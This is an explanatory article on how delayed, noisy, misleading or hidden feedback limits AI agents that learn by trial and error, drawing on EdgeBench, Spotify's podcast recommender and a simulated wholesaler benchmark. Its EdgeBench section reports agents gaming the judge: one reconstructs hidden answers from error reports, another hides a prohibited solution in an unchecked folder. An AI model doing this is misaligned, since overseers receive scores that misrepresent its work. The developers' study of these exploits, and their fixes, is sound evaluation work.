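# Delayed, noisy and misleading feedback: the limits of trial and error for AI agents

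## What a trial can teach an agent, and four ways the lesson fails

Trial and error is a way of reaching a goal by acting, observing what happens and adjusting the next attempt, without predicting the result. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal and sees their results. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which reads each result and writes the next action, such as a computer command or an order to a supplier. Such an agent can often manage with little planning, because it can try something and look at the result. How well this works depends on its feedback, meaning the observations that bear on whether its actions served the goal.

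*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the loop in standard notation. At each step *t*, the environment (everything the agent acts on) is in some state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The agent receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent then receives a new observation. An episode is one complete run of a task, from start to final score.

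An agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which Zhu defines as a mapping from the whole history of observations and actions to probabilities for the next action. Because the history is the input, an agent can learn within an episode while its policy stays fixed. For example, when a command fails, the error message is added to the history, and the same policy can then produce a different command. Between episodes, a developer can change the policy itself by training the agent further or rewriting its instructions. This is also trial and error, with each episode as one trial.

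Instead of trying an action to see what happens, an agent can predict the result with a world model, which here means knowledge of what will follow from an action. (Zhu uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions.) Often the agent can skip the prediction, try the action and observe the result. A programmer who cannot remember whether a function counts from zero or one can run it and read the output, which takes a second and requires no theory of how the function works. But this works only when trials use few resources, and Zhu points out that many real environments offer neither such trials nor a way to reset and start over.

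### What a click is worth

A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, an agent with no other information may need to try them all, which would take about 317 years at one try per second.

Now suppose that each dial clicks when it reaches its right digit. The agent can find the first digit in at most ten tries, then move to the next dial. It needs at most 100 tries in all, which takes less than two minutes. An eleventh dial would add at most ten more tries, whereas on the silent lock it would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

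Each response rules out more combinations in the second case, though the agent is no cleverer and knows nothing more about locks. On the silent lock, a failed try eliminates one combination out of 10 billion, and nine right dials with one wrong produce the same response as ten wrong dials. On the clicking lock, a single turn of the first dial that produces no click eliminates a billion combinations.

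Four properties make the clicks this useful. They come immediately, they are accurate, each dial clicks at the digit that opens the lock, and a click depends only on what the agent can see. Some tasks for AI agents come fairly close to this. *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 day-long tasks, lets agents run their own local checks as often as they like and also submit work to a separate judge for a score.

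In many other tasks at least one property is missing. The corresponding failures are delay, noise, misleading feedback and partial observability.

### Late clicks and random clicks

Delay is the time, or the number of further decisions, between an action and the feedback on it. A farmer who changes a herd's feed in March sees the difference in the milk in May, after the herd has also moved to new pasture.

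An agent facing a delay can wait for each result before it acts again, or carry on and work out later which action caused which result. If it waited, and each click took 60 days to arrive, 100 tries would take more than 16 years. If it carries on, it will have turned several dials by the time a click sounds, and may not know which turn produced it.

Credit assignment, a term that dates to 1961, is the problem of working out which earlier decisions caused a later result. It is hardest when the only feedback is one result at the end, as in chess, where dozens of moves lead to a single win or loss. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem in training language-model agents. When a whole episode gets one score, a wrong step near the start gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct steps after it.

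Two papers study delayed feedback in commercial settings. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) deals with podcast recommendations at Spotify, where success is measured by a listener's engagement over the 60 days after discovering a show, though partial signals arrive earlier. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) has a language model do the buying for a simulated produce wholesaler over a 90-day quarter, in which one day's choices affect the business for weeks.

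Noise is random error in feedback, which averages out over repeated trials. For example, a poker player can win a hand despite playing it badly. Suppose each dial on the lock clicks eight times out of ten at its right digit and two times out of ten at any wrong one. One click then proves little. But if the agent tries every digit 20 times and keeps the one with the most clicks, the chance that any of the ten dials ends up wrong is well under 1 per cent. This takes 2,000 tries instead of 100, still far fewer than the 10 billion possible combinations.

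*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) concerns loops that propose several sets of instructions for a language model, score each on a small set of examples and keep the best scorer. The highest of several noisy scores is probably a lucky one. A held-out score, measured on items that were not used to choose or train what is being scored, is fairer because the luck does not carry over.

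### Errors that repetition leaves in place

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the medical writer Lewis Thomas's story of a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was known for spotting typhoid fever before other doctors could. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and the patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because his hands were carrying the disease from one to the next. Each case seemed to confirm his skill, and more cases would only have strengthened that false impression.

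Misleading feedback errs in a consistent direction, so repetition does not correct it. On the lock, a worn dial might always click at 7 when the right digit is 3. An agent with only the clicks to go on would never discover the error. An agent that can also pull the handle will find that the lock stays shut, and can then identify the faulty dial by changing one dial at a time, in at most 90 further tries.

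Misleading feedback often comes from a proxy, a quick or easy measure that stands in for the real goal. Automated tests, for example, are a proxy for working software. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines code that passes its tests but that the project's maintainers would reject.

Measurement science distinguishes precisely between noise and consistent error. NIST, the US standards institute, defines random error as a measurement minus the average that infinitely many repeats would give. Any error left in that average is systematic, or consistent. According to JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, the variance of an average equals the variance of a single observation divided by the number of observations *n*. The typical random error therefore shrinks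 in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

If an agent completes a task about half the time, a single pass or fail result has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, and the average of *n* results has a typical random error of 50/√*n* points. If the grader also passes some faulty work, making the measured rate five points too high, the typical total error is √(5² + 50²/*n*) points.

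| Trials | Random error (points) | Consistent error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 | 5 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The first few hundred trials are useful, but later ones add almost nothing, and the agent cannot tell this from its own data. After 10,000 trials, the scatter of the results implies an uncertainty of half a point, but the estimate is off by ten times that. JCGM notes that an unrecognised systematic effect adds to the error but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty. Once someone recognises the effect, they can measure it and correct for it, so one independent check can be more useful than thousands of repeated trials.

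A consistent error is harmless if it is the same for every option and the agent only has to choose the best one, because the ranking stays the same. An error that favours some options over others can change the ranking. Suppose method A produces correct work 50 per cent of the time and the tests miss a tenth of its faults, so it scores 55 per cent. Method B is correct only 45 per cent of the time, but its faults are subtler and the tests miss three in ten of them, so it scores 61.5 per cent. With 16 trials of each, A scores higher by chance roughly three times in ten. With 1,000 trials of each, A almost never scores higher, so more feedback makes the agent more likely to choose the worse method.

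An older account of how people learn from experience makes the same distinction. In 2001 Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate and links outcomes to the right actions, while in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues still count an environment as kind if its only flaw is random error, and call it wicked if what people learn from differs systematically from what they must later judge.

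A learner's own choices can also turn noise into lasting error. Hogarth and colleagues list the "hot stove" effect, in which managers drop a new process because its immediate results were bad and never try it again. The bad results may have been due to chance, but the managers can't average out the noise because they have stopped running trials.

### A state that the agent cannot see

A baker who sells out by noon knows how many loaves sold but not how many customers left without one. This is an example of partial observability, in which the agent can't directly see the state that determines results and has to infer it.

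A hidden state is easy to mistake for noise, because the same action gives different results on different days. Suppose the lock has a lever inside its case that the agent cannot see, and the lever switches between two combinations. The first dial clicks at 3 when the lever is up and at 8 when it is down. If the lever's position changes at random overnight, an agent that averages over a few hundred days will find that 3 and 8 each click about half the time. Those averages are accurate, but the agent can't use them to work out which combination opens the lock on a given day.

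It helps to treat the click as evidence about the lever. If the first dial clicks at 3 this morning, the lever is up, and the agent can set the other nine dials to the digits that go with that position. Instead of averaging the results of each action, the agent keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible hidden states, and updates it as observations arrive. Zhang argues that hidden state differs from noise in kind. When a record contains only the text of what an agent saw and did, a hidden state can make it impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt, however long the record grows. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) illustrates this failure with an agent that orders stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. The agent reads symptoms such as freight quotes and waiting times at the port, but never directly observes the state that drives its costs.

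To use the click at 3, the agent must already know that a lever exists and which digits go with each position. It could have built this small world model from earlier trials by carefully noting which digits clicked on the same day. Trials are therefore still useful, but repeating whatever worked last time is no longer enough. How much of a model a capable agent must have is partly a mathematical question, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a theorem about it for agents that can reach a wide enough range of goals.

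These failures can also occur together. *CEO-Bench* (2026) gives an agent a simulated software company with $1 million in cash and no customers, and grades it on the cash it holds after 500 days. Spending on the product lowers the cash balance immediately, while a better product attracts subscriptions that bring in money later. This week's balance is immediate, accurate feedback, but a poor proxy for the balance on day 500. An agent that repeated whatever raised it would soon stop spending on the product.

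## Day-long tasks with frequent scoring: where trial and error works

*EdgeBench* is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, that gives agents feedback nearly as good as the clicks on the lock. ByteDance Seed, the Chinese company's AI research group, published it in July 2026. Of its 134 tasks, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation (finding a good arrangement among a vast number), 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in computer-checked mathematics and 8 in games. One task is to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language. The tasks take human experts an average of 57 hours, among those for which the developers recorded a time.

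The developers chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the top score, so that an agent always has something left to improve. They ran five models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, and the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) three times on every task for 12 hours each time, a total of 402 runs per model. Including their other experiments, they collected about 38,000 hours of interaction.

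### Local tests and a separate judge

An agent gets feedback in two loops. In the inner loop, it runs its own checks in an isolated computing environment that holds the task's materials and some tests. In the outer loop, it submits its work to a judge, a program in a separate environment that the agent cannot inspect. The judge runs the work on hidden cases or grades it against private criteria, then returns a score and sometimes a diagnosis. The outer loop is slower because submissions queue and many tasks require a wait between submissions, but the agent can keep working in the meantime.

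The outer loop guards against an agent fitting its work to the inner one. Suppose an agent is writing a program that plans delivery routes and has ten sample maps to test it on. If it keeps every change that improves its score on them, it will eventually keep some that help only on those maps. Its local score will then keep rising while the program gets no better at planning routes in general. The held-out score from the judge's maps still measures general skill if the hidden cases are thorough enough to catch faulty work. But each time the agent uses the judge's score to choose its next change, the hidden cases influence the work a little more and the score becomes a less reliable check, which is one reason to limit submissions.

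In one run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the signal analysis from the first detection of gravitational waves, and it raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. After four hours, the agent's general changes to the signal processing had stopped helping. It used the judge's score for each component to find the largest gap, which was in the motion of the two black holes. That component scored 64 and counted for 30 per cent of the total. The agent worked on it alone for about an hour and raised it to 89, adding 7.4 points to the total.

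### The curve and its three parameters

For each model, the developers took the best score so far on every task at each moment and averaged these over all the tasks. The averages closely follow a curve called a log-sigmoid, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub>/t)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time spent on the task and S(t) is the average best score so far. S<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling the curve approaches, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. For Opus 4.8, the fitted values are a ceiling of 55 points, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a β of 0.93. After two hours, t<sub>mid</sub>/t is 0.4, and 0.4 to the power 0.93 is about 0.43, so the curve gives 55/1.43, or 38.6 points. The measured average was 39.0.

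| Hours | Curve for Opus 4.8 | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| 12 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

By the same formula, a further 12 hours would add only about 2 points.

The ceiling needs more caution than the other parameters. GLM-5.1 has a fitted ceiling of 63, higher than that of Opus 4.8, although it averaged only 37.4 after 12 hours. Its score rises so gradually (midpoint 4.8 hours, β 0.44) that, under the formula, it would reach 90 per cent of the ceiling only after about 700 hours, nearly 60 times the length of the runs used for the fit. The developers warn against reading the ceiling as an absolute limit.

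The developers explain the curve's shape by treating a score as many small units, each of which makes others easier to gain. Once a program runs, the agent can debug it, and once the agent has proved a lemma, it can use that lemma in the next proof. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and at the end because little remains to gain. If *x* is the fraction of the ceiling reached so far, the rate of progress per unit of logarithmic time is βx(1 − x), which is greatest halfway up. Solving that equation gives the curve. They use logarithmic time because they also assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. They expect the formula to fail in some settings, including those with fixed evaluation delays or batched feedback.

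### How good the fit is

R², the share of the variation in scores that a curve accounts for, averaged 0.998 across the five models. The developers also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and R² stayed at or above 0.993. A curve fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point for every model.

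These figures are a little less impressive than they look, because an average of best-so-far scores can only rise, and it rises smoothly. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of about 0.40 points, against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The developers acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish between the closest candidates and that they prefer the log-sigmoid because of the explanation behind it.

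Progress is also regular only on average. The fitting error shrinks steadily as more tasks are averaged, while scores on single tasks stall and jump. On a task that asks for a computer-checked proof of a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both averaged 50.6 after six hours. Opus 4.8 gained nothing in the next six hours, while GPT-5.5 reached 75.1 by hour ten. An agent stuck at 50.6 cannot tell from the average curve whether another hour will help.

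In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these results together with those of a similar benchmark, AutoLab. Average scores kept rising in all ten task categories they examined, but the gains came from fewer and fewer models. The share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83 per cent in the first interval they measured to 48 per cent in the last. They also devised a rule that stops a run when the forecast gain no longer justifies continuing. When they applied it to the recorded scores from *EdgeBench*, it saved about a third of the running time and lost 3.3 per cent of the score.

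### Learning speed across model generations

To test whether newer models learn faster, and don't just start with more knowledge, the developers picked 18 tasks on which every model scored about 7 points out of 100 on its first attempt, then measured the average gain over two hours. That gain grew about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the two best models at each date gives a doubling about every three months. Newer models did not always submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best.

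The estimate is based on 18 tasks and less than a year of releases. The measured gain also cannot keep doubling for long, because the scale has only 100 points.

### Experience against fresh starts

An agent's best score can rise without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances of a lucky result. To separate learning from luck, the developers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways. The agent either worked continuously for 12 hours, keeping its files, notes and feedback, or made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. Since restarts can improve only by luck, the 6.9-point difference is an estimate of how much the accumulated experience helped.

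How much text an agent can take in at once also matters. On 42 tasks, the developers compared a version of Opus 4.8 that could take in a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with one limited to 200,000. The million-token version was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and still 4.4 points ahead after 12.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Slow Down* that experience does not stay this valuable indefinitely. They ran four agents on 14 other open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session, and compared the gain from continuing at each point with the gain expected from fresh attempts. The gain from fresh attempts can be calculated. If an agent makes *n* + *m* independent attempts of equal quality, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale from chess, where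 a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, that is a lead of 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(n/m). Fresh attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the problem.

Several agents beat this rate early in a session, but when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. They then divided 100 million tokens in different ways on one shape-packing problem. Three sessions came out 264 Elo points ahead of one long session, which corresponds to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons, and 355 points ahead of ten short ones. One long session therefore did better than many short ones, as in the ByteDance Seed experiment. On one programming-contest problem, the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents, so the agents had not simply run out of possible improvements.

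### What the benchmark provides

Many of these tasks would give slow feedback outside a benchmark. One asks the agent to predict the remaining life of battery cells it has not seen. An engineer who makes that prediction about new cells has to wait until they wear out, but the judge can score the agent's predictions promptly because someone has already tested the cells and recorded the results. Another task asks the agent to write a program that runs a transport company in a computer game, where the agent can see whether the company grows or fails without waiting years.

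A bad trial also does little harm. The benchmark counts the best submission of the run, so a worse one only wastes some time. A shop that orders too much stock has spent the money, and must make its next order with less cash and the extra stock. In the gravitational-wave run, nearly nine submissions in ten brought no meaningful improvement, a failure rate that would ruin a shop.

### The work behind a valid score

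The developers had to work to make the judge's scores measure the intended skill. While building the tasks, they searched the agents' records for high scores that did not reflect that skill, and found several.

In one task, agents had to write a program that simulates fluid flow past a cylinder. The judge reported the size of the error on every hidden case, which is enough to work out the answers. If a guess of 5 is off by 2, the answer is 3 or 7, and one more guess shows which. One agent made more than 400 submissions, reconstructed the hidden answers and submitted a table of them. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used physics scored 0.165.

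In a task about controlling a walking robot, the judge tested each controller on a single episode with a fixed random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in a simulation. One controller scored 301.5 on the judge's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. Fixing the seed removed the noise from the feedback but introduced a consistent error. In the dungeon game NetHack, the seed was not fixed, and keeping the best of many noisy scores inflated the result. An agent's best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, while its mean was 484.

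In another task, the checks against cheating skipped one folder, so an agent moved a prohibited solution into it and passed 82 of 84 hidden cases.

The developers revised or dropped the affected tasks. They tested controllers on several hidden seeds, limited submissions, extended the checks to every folder the agent could write to and cut off internet access where the answers were public. They also made some feedback less detailed, which removes information that can help an agent improve. Separate scores for each component helped the agent in the gravitational-wave task find the weakest one, but separate errors for each case revealed the answers in the fluid task. Designers have to decide for each task how much detail helps an agent improve without letting it skip the problem.

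Some of the released tasks still had faults. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the public part of the benchmark. It used 49 of the 51 tasks that ByteDance Seed had released, leaving out two that had implementation faults or let agents raise the score without doing the work.

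## Recommending podcasts when success takes 60 days to see

The agent in the gravitational-wave run received 224 scores in 12 hours. A system that recommends new podcasts on Spotify gets its first full result after about two months, because the aim is for listeners to keep coming back to a show. The agent here is a recommendation algorithm, not a language model. It recommends a show to a listener, and its feedback is what the listener does afterwards.

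Spotify measures a podcast recommendation's success by the show's stickiness, which is the number of days on which a listener returns to the show in the 59 days after first hearing it. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) explain that a 60-day window is long enough to reveal a listening habit and short enough to measure in an experiment.

### What a quick proxy costs

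Spotify previously ranked shows by the probability that a listener would try them. That proxy gives an answer almost at once, but the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Maystre and colleagues instead scored each show by the number of listening days a recommendation should produce:

score = P(listener tries the show) × (1 + expected return days)

Suppose 10 in 100 people who are recommended a true-crime show try it and then listen on two more days, while 6 in 100 who are recommended a history show try it and then listen on seven more. The true-crime show averages 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 listening days per recommendation and the history show averages 0.06 × 8 = 0.48, but ranking by first plays would put the true-crime show ahead.

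The researchers compared the ranking methods in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product. For one week, listeners in 12 countries or regions saw a single recommended show on the app's home screen, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. All the methods picked the same show for about 37 per cent of users. Among the other users, the long-term score led to 81 per cent more minutes of listening to the recommended show than the old ranking did, and 32 per cent more days of listening, although fewer people tried the show. Median listening time also rose by more than 80 per cent, so the gain did not come from just a few devoted fans.

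A second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, listeners who saw the long-term ranking spent 1.7 per cent more time on podcasts across the app. The gain took many weeks to build up, so a measurement in the first weeks might have badly understated it.

### Why more listeners do not shorten the wait

To estimate a show's stickiness directly, Spotify needs listeners who discovered it at least 60 days ago. A show released last week has none, so the system that Maystre and colleagues built gave every such show a default value, whatever its content, and could not tell which ones listeners would keep returning to.

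This is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The regret of a choice is the difference between the average payoff of the best option and that of the chosen one. The agent must sometimes try options it knows little about, and each may turn out worse than the best option it already knows.

In most bandit problems, an agent learns faster when it makes more choices. But a podcast service with hundreds of millions of listeners can make millions of recommendations before the first 60-day result arrives, and an agent that learns only from completed results learns nothing from them until then. Suppose there are 200 new shows whose true stickiness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best show will on average be about 2.7 above the mean, so an agent that picks blindly loses an average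 of about 2.7 per recommendation for the first 60 days. Over 180 days, that adds about 0.9 to its average regret, whether it serves a thousand listeners a day or ten million.

*Impatient Bandits* proves this point in general. When early data are uninformative, the upper limit on average regret has two parts. One comes from noise and falls tenfold when the number of listeners rises a hundredfold. The other comes from delay and depends on the length of the delay as a share of the total time, not on the number of listeners.

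### How the impatient bandit works

The researchers' solution relies on the 60-day result arriving gradually. A listener who discovers a show on Monday may return on Tuesday and again on Saturday, and each day reveals a little more of the final count. They call this progressive feedback. To use it, the agent must know how early listening relates to later listening, which it cannot learn from a new show in time.

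It learns this from old shows. The first version of *Impatient Bandits*, from 2023, used 8.77 million listening records, each a list of yes-or-no entries for the 59 days after a discovery. It trained on 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested on 200 from early 2022. It estimated three things from the training shows: the average listening pattern, how much shows differ from each other on each day and how those differences correlate across days, and how much individual listeners vary around their show's average.

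These estimates form the starting belief about any new show. Each day the agent compares what listeners did with what it expected and shifts its belief accordingly. For a single day *j* of listening, the shift in its estimate for a later day *k* is

shift = C<sub>kj</sub> / (C<sub>jj</sub> + N/n) × (observed − expected)

where C<sub>kj</sub> is the covariance between the two days across past shows (a measure of how far they rise and fall together), C<sub>jj</sub> is the variance of day *j* across past shows, N is the variance among individual listeners and *n* is the number of listeners so far. Suppose 20 per cent of listeners usually return on the second day, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between shows, and 30 of a new show's first 100 listeners return. Then C<sub>jj</sub> is 0.0025 and N/n is 0.0016, so the agent raises its estimate of the show's true second-day rate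 from 20 to about 26 per cent, crediting the rest to chance. If the covariance with day 30 is 0.001, it also raises its estimate for day 30 by 2.4 points, although no listener has reached day 30 yet. The full method does the same calculation for all the days at once.

This works quickly on Spotify's data. With enough listeners to average out individual differences, eight days of listening account for half of the variation in stickiness between shows, and a month accounts for 95 per cent.

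The agent then chooses a show by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For each recommendation, it draws one random value from its belief about each show and recommends the show with the highest draw. Suppose the agent believes that an established show has a stickiness of 4.0 days, give or take 0.2, and that a new one has 3.5, give or take 1.0. The new show will draw the higher value, and so be recommended, about 31 per cent of the time. If a week of data leaves the estimate at 3.5 but narrows the uncertainty to 0.2, its share of recommendations falls to about 4 per cent. If the data raise the estimate to 4.5 with the same narrow uncertainty, its share rises to about 96 per cent.

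The random draw in Thompson sampling is especially useful when feedback is delayed. A rule that always picks the most promising show would recommend the same one to every listener until the agent's beliefs changed, which might take days. The draw spreads recommendations over all the shows that could plausibly be best, so the agent learns about many of them while it waits.

### How much an early signal is worth

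How much all this helps depends on how closely early listening tracks the final result. Suppose the true quality of new shows has variance 1, and an early signal has a correlation of ρ with it. With enough listeners to average out the noise in the signal, the remaining variance is 1 − ρ². A signal with a correlation of 0.8 removes 64 per cent of the variance, while one with a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9 per cent.

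| Correlation with true quality | Variance removed | Remaining standard deviation | Chance that a show with a good early signal is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.87 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.60 | 91% |

In the last column, a good signal means one standard deviation above the mean. Another million early plays would not improve any of these figures, because the remaining uncertainty is about what listeners will do later, which the early signal does not contain.

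*Impatient Bandits* turns this into a general measure called the value of progressive feedback. It is the amount of information that partial listening data add about a show's true quality, beyond what the completed 60-day results provide. It depends on the shows and listeners, not on the algorithm, so a company can estimate it from old records before running a new trial.

The regret bound is a proven upper limit on expected regret. It equals the bound for an agent that learns only from completed results, multiplied by e<sup>−V</sup>, where V is the value of progressive feedback. In the example above, before any 60-day result has arrived, this factor equals the remaining standard deviation, so a signal with a correlation of 0.8 lowers the bound by 40 per cent and one with a correlation of 0.3 lowers it by about 5 per cent. A perfect signal would make the agent behave as if there were no delay.

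When early signals don't predict the final result, V is zero and the agent does no better than if it waited the full 60 days for feedback. In the meantime, it could use only what it knows about a show before anyone listens, such as its category. That would not help much on Spotify, because stickiness varies far more within categories than between them.

### Simulated recommendations

To test the method, the researchers built a simulation from real listening data. Whenever an algorithm recommended one of 200 shows, the simulation picked a real listener's record for that show at random and revealed it day by day. The researchers compared four versions of Thompson sampling that differed only in their feedback. The first used only completed 60-day results, the second used a day-two proxy (whether the listener came back the day after discovery), and the third used progressive feedback. The fourth,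 the oracle, received all 60 days of data immediately, which is impossible in practice but shows the best achievable performance.

In the 2023 experiments, which simulated 180 days, the day-two version did about as well as the progressive one for the first month. After that, the day-two version's regret stopped falling because it had settled on a small group of shows that were good at bringing people back once but not the best over two months. The version that waited did badly until completed results arrived. The progressive version came close to the oracle.

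Waiting looks even worse when the catalogue keeps changing. Another simulation in *Impatient Bandits* gave the agent 60 shows to choose from and replaced the oldest with a new one each day, so every show left the catalogue about when its first results came in. Over 340 days, the waiting version did no better than the day-two proxy, and the progressive version had less than half the regret of either.

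In the most informative comparison, the researchers removed the training on past shows. The progressive algorithm received the same daily data but started with an uninformative belief, treating each day's listening as unrelated to any other day's. Its regret was then about the same as that of the version that waited. Daily feedback had been valuable only because the agent had already learned from past shows what that feedback predicted. It had learned a narrow world model, which forecast later listening from earlier listening and contained nothing about why people like a show.

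### The live test

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test of the method with hundreds of millions of users. The test changed the order of shows in "Shows you might like", a home-screen row of up to 20 podcasts that the user has never played. The control group saw the ranking that Maystre and colleagues had developed, which estimated stickiness only from completed 60-day records. The treatment group's ranking was the same, except that its stickiness estimate also used partial records.

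The two groups saw nearly the same number of recommendations for recently released shows, but nearly 30 per cent more of the treatment group's recommendations led someone to try the show. Listening days, return days and minutes over the following 60 days were all more than 50 per cent higher per recommendation. Six months later, the researchers checked which of the shows had turned out to be sticky and found that the new method had moved recommendations away from the less sticky half and towards the stickiest ones.

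Across all shows in the row, old and new, listening days per recommendation rose by 7 per cent, and minutes and return days rose by more than 10 per cent. Slightly fewer recommendations led to a first play. Spotify later extended the method to other parts of the app and then to all users.

These figures count only listening that began with a click in that row, so they do not measure the rise in total listening. The test also left out Thompson sampling, because exploration was not a priority for the teams involved. The algorithm instead ranked shows by its best current estimate. The live results are therefore good evidence that updating beliefs from partial data works, but the evidence for the complete method, including exploration, comes from the simulations.

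### When the link between early and late results changes

The method needs a record of similar past cases, as the simulation without training showed. A platform launching its first audiobooks would have no old audiobooks to learn from. Even with a record, the researchers give no guarantee about when past data will produce an accurate starting belief. They also assume that a listener's response to a show does not depend on what the system recommends to other people. Their bandit does not plan for how its choices affect what it can do later.

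A more serious difficulty is that the past relationship between early and late results may not hold. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), on estimating long-term effects from short experiments, describes two assumptions that such methods commonly need. Surrogacy means that once the early signals are known, knowing which option produced them doesn't help predict the late result. Comparability means that early and late results relate to each other in the new case as they did in the old data.

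Suppose podcast makers start releasing a whole season in one week instead of one episode a week. Early listening would rise, later listening would fall, and the trained model would wrongly predict lasting interest from the busy first week. If the correlation between early signals and final quality had dropped from 0.8 to 0.3, an agent still using 0.8 would give shows with good early signals a 91 per cent chance of being above average, when the true figure was 62 per cent. More listeners would make the agent more confident in its wrong forecasts. Completed results would correct its estimates for individual shows, but 60 days late.

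The agent's own company can also change the correlation. Maystre and colleagues point out that a first recommendation may be valuable only if the app shows the podcast to the listener again later, and different teams at Spotify control different parts of the app. If one team stopped bringing back shows that people had already tried, the correlation between first-week and 60-day listening might weaken even if the shows stayed the same.

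Such failures can be hard to notice. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) compared seven ways of estimating an experiment's effect before its long-term results are complete, including the surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from short-term signals. The index gave precise answers when its assumptions held. They did not hold in an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where its estimates were off by about 25 per cent and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 7 per cent of the time. A statistical check for this kind of error raised a warning in only 11 per cent of the trials. For the main analysis, Chen recommends a different method that corrects the predictions using the long-term outcomes already available. This works only if those outcomes come from a representative sample of customers.

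Results from companies that use surrogates routinely are more encouraging, though not uniformly. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days, across 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The conclusions agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but agreement is easy when many changes have no detectable effect. In one comparison, the predictions identified 79 per cent of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching; in another, they identified 65 per cent. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix later chose a new proxy by checking candidate launch rules against the long-term measure in 123 past tests.

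*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse, but they named exceptions, including changes to content quality. Facebook once switched off some of its quality filters, including the one for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

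One participant described how a company can make a good proxy unreliable by optimizing for it. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the notifications would not create the interest that had made it a good predictor of activity on day 60. The specialists agreed that a company cannot validate a proxy without running at least a few experiments for the full period.

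## A simulated wholesale buyer whose mistakes surface weeks later

Spotify's algorithm got its results late, but the app recorded every return visit accurately, whatever the algorithm had recommended. An agent that buys stock for a shop also gets its results late, and its own orders limit what the sales records can show. Shardul Bansal, Seth Schilbe and Jarrod Barnes of the company Oro AI built SMB Bench, a benchmark based on this problem, and described it in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*.

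The simulated produce wholesaler trades for one quarter (days 0 to 89) and sells 18 to 20 perishable items. Walk-in shoppers buy them at the shelf price, and six restaurants and caterers with accounts order in advance at a price fixed when they order.

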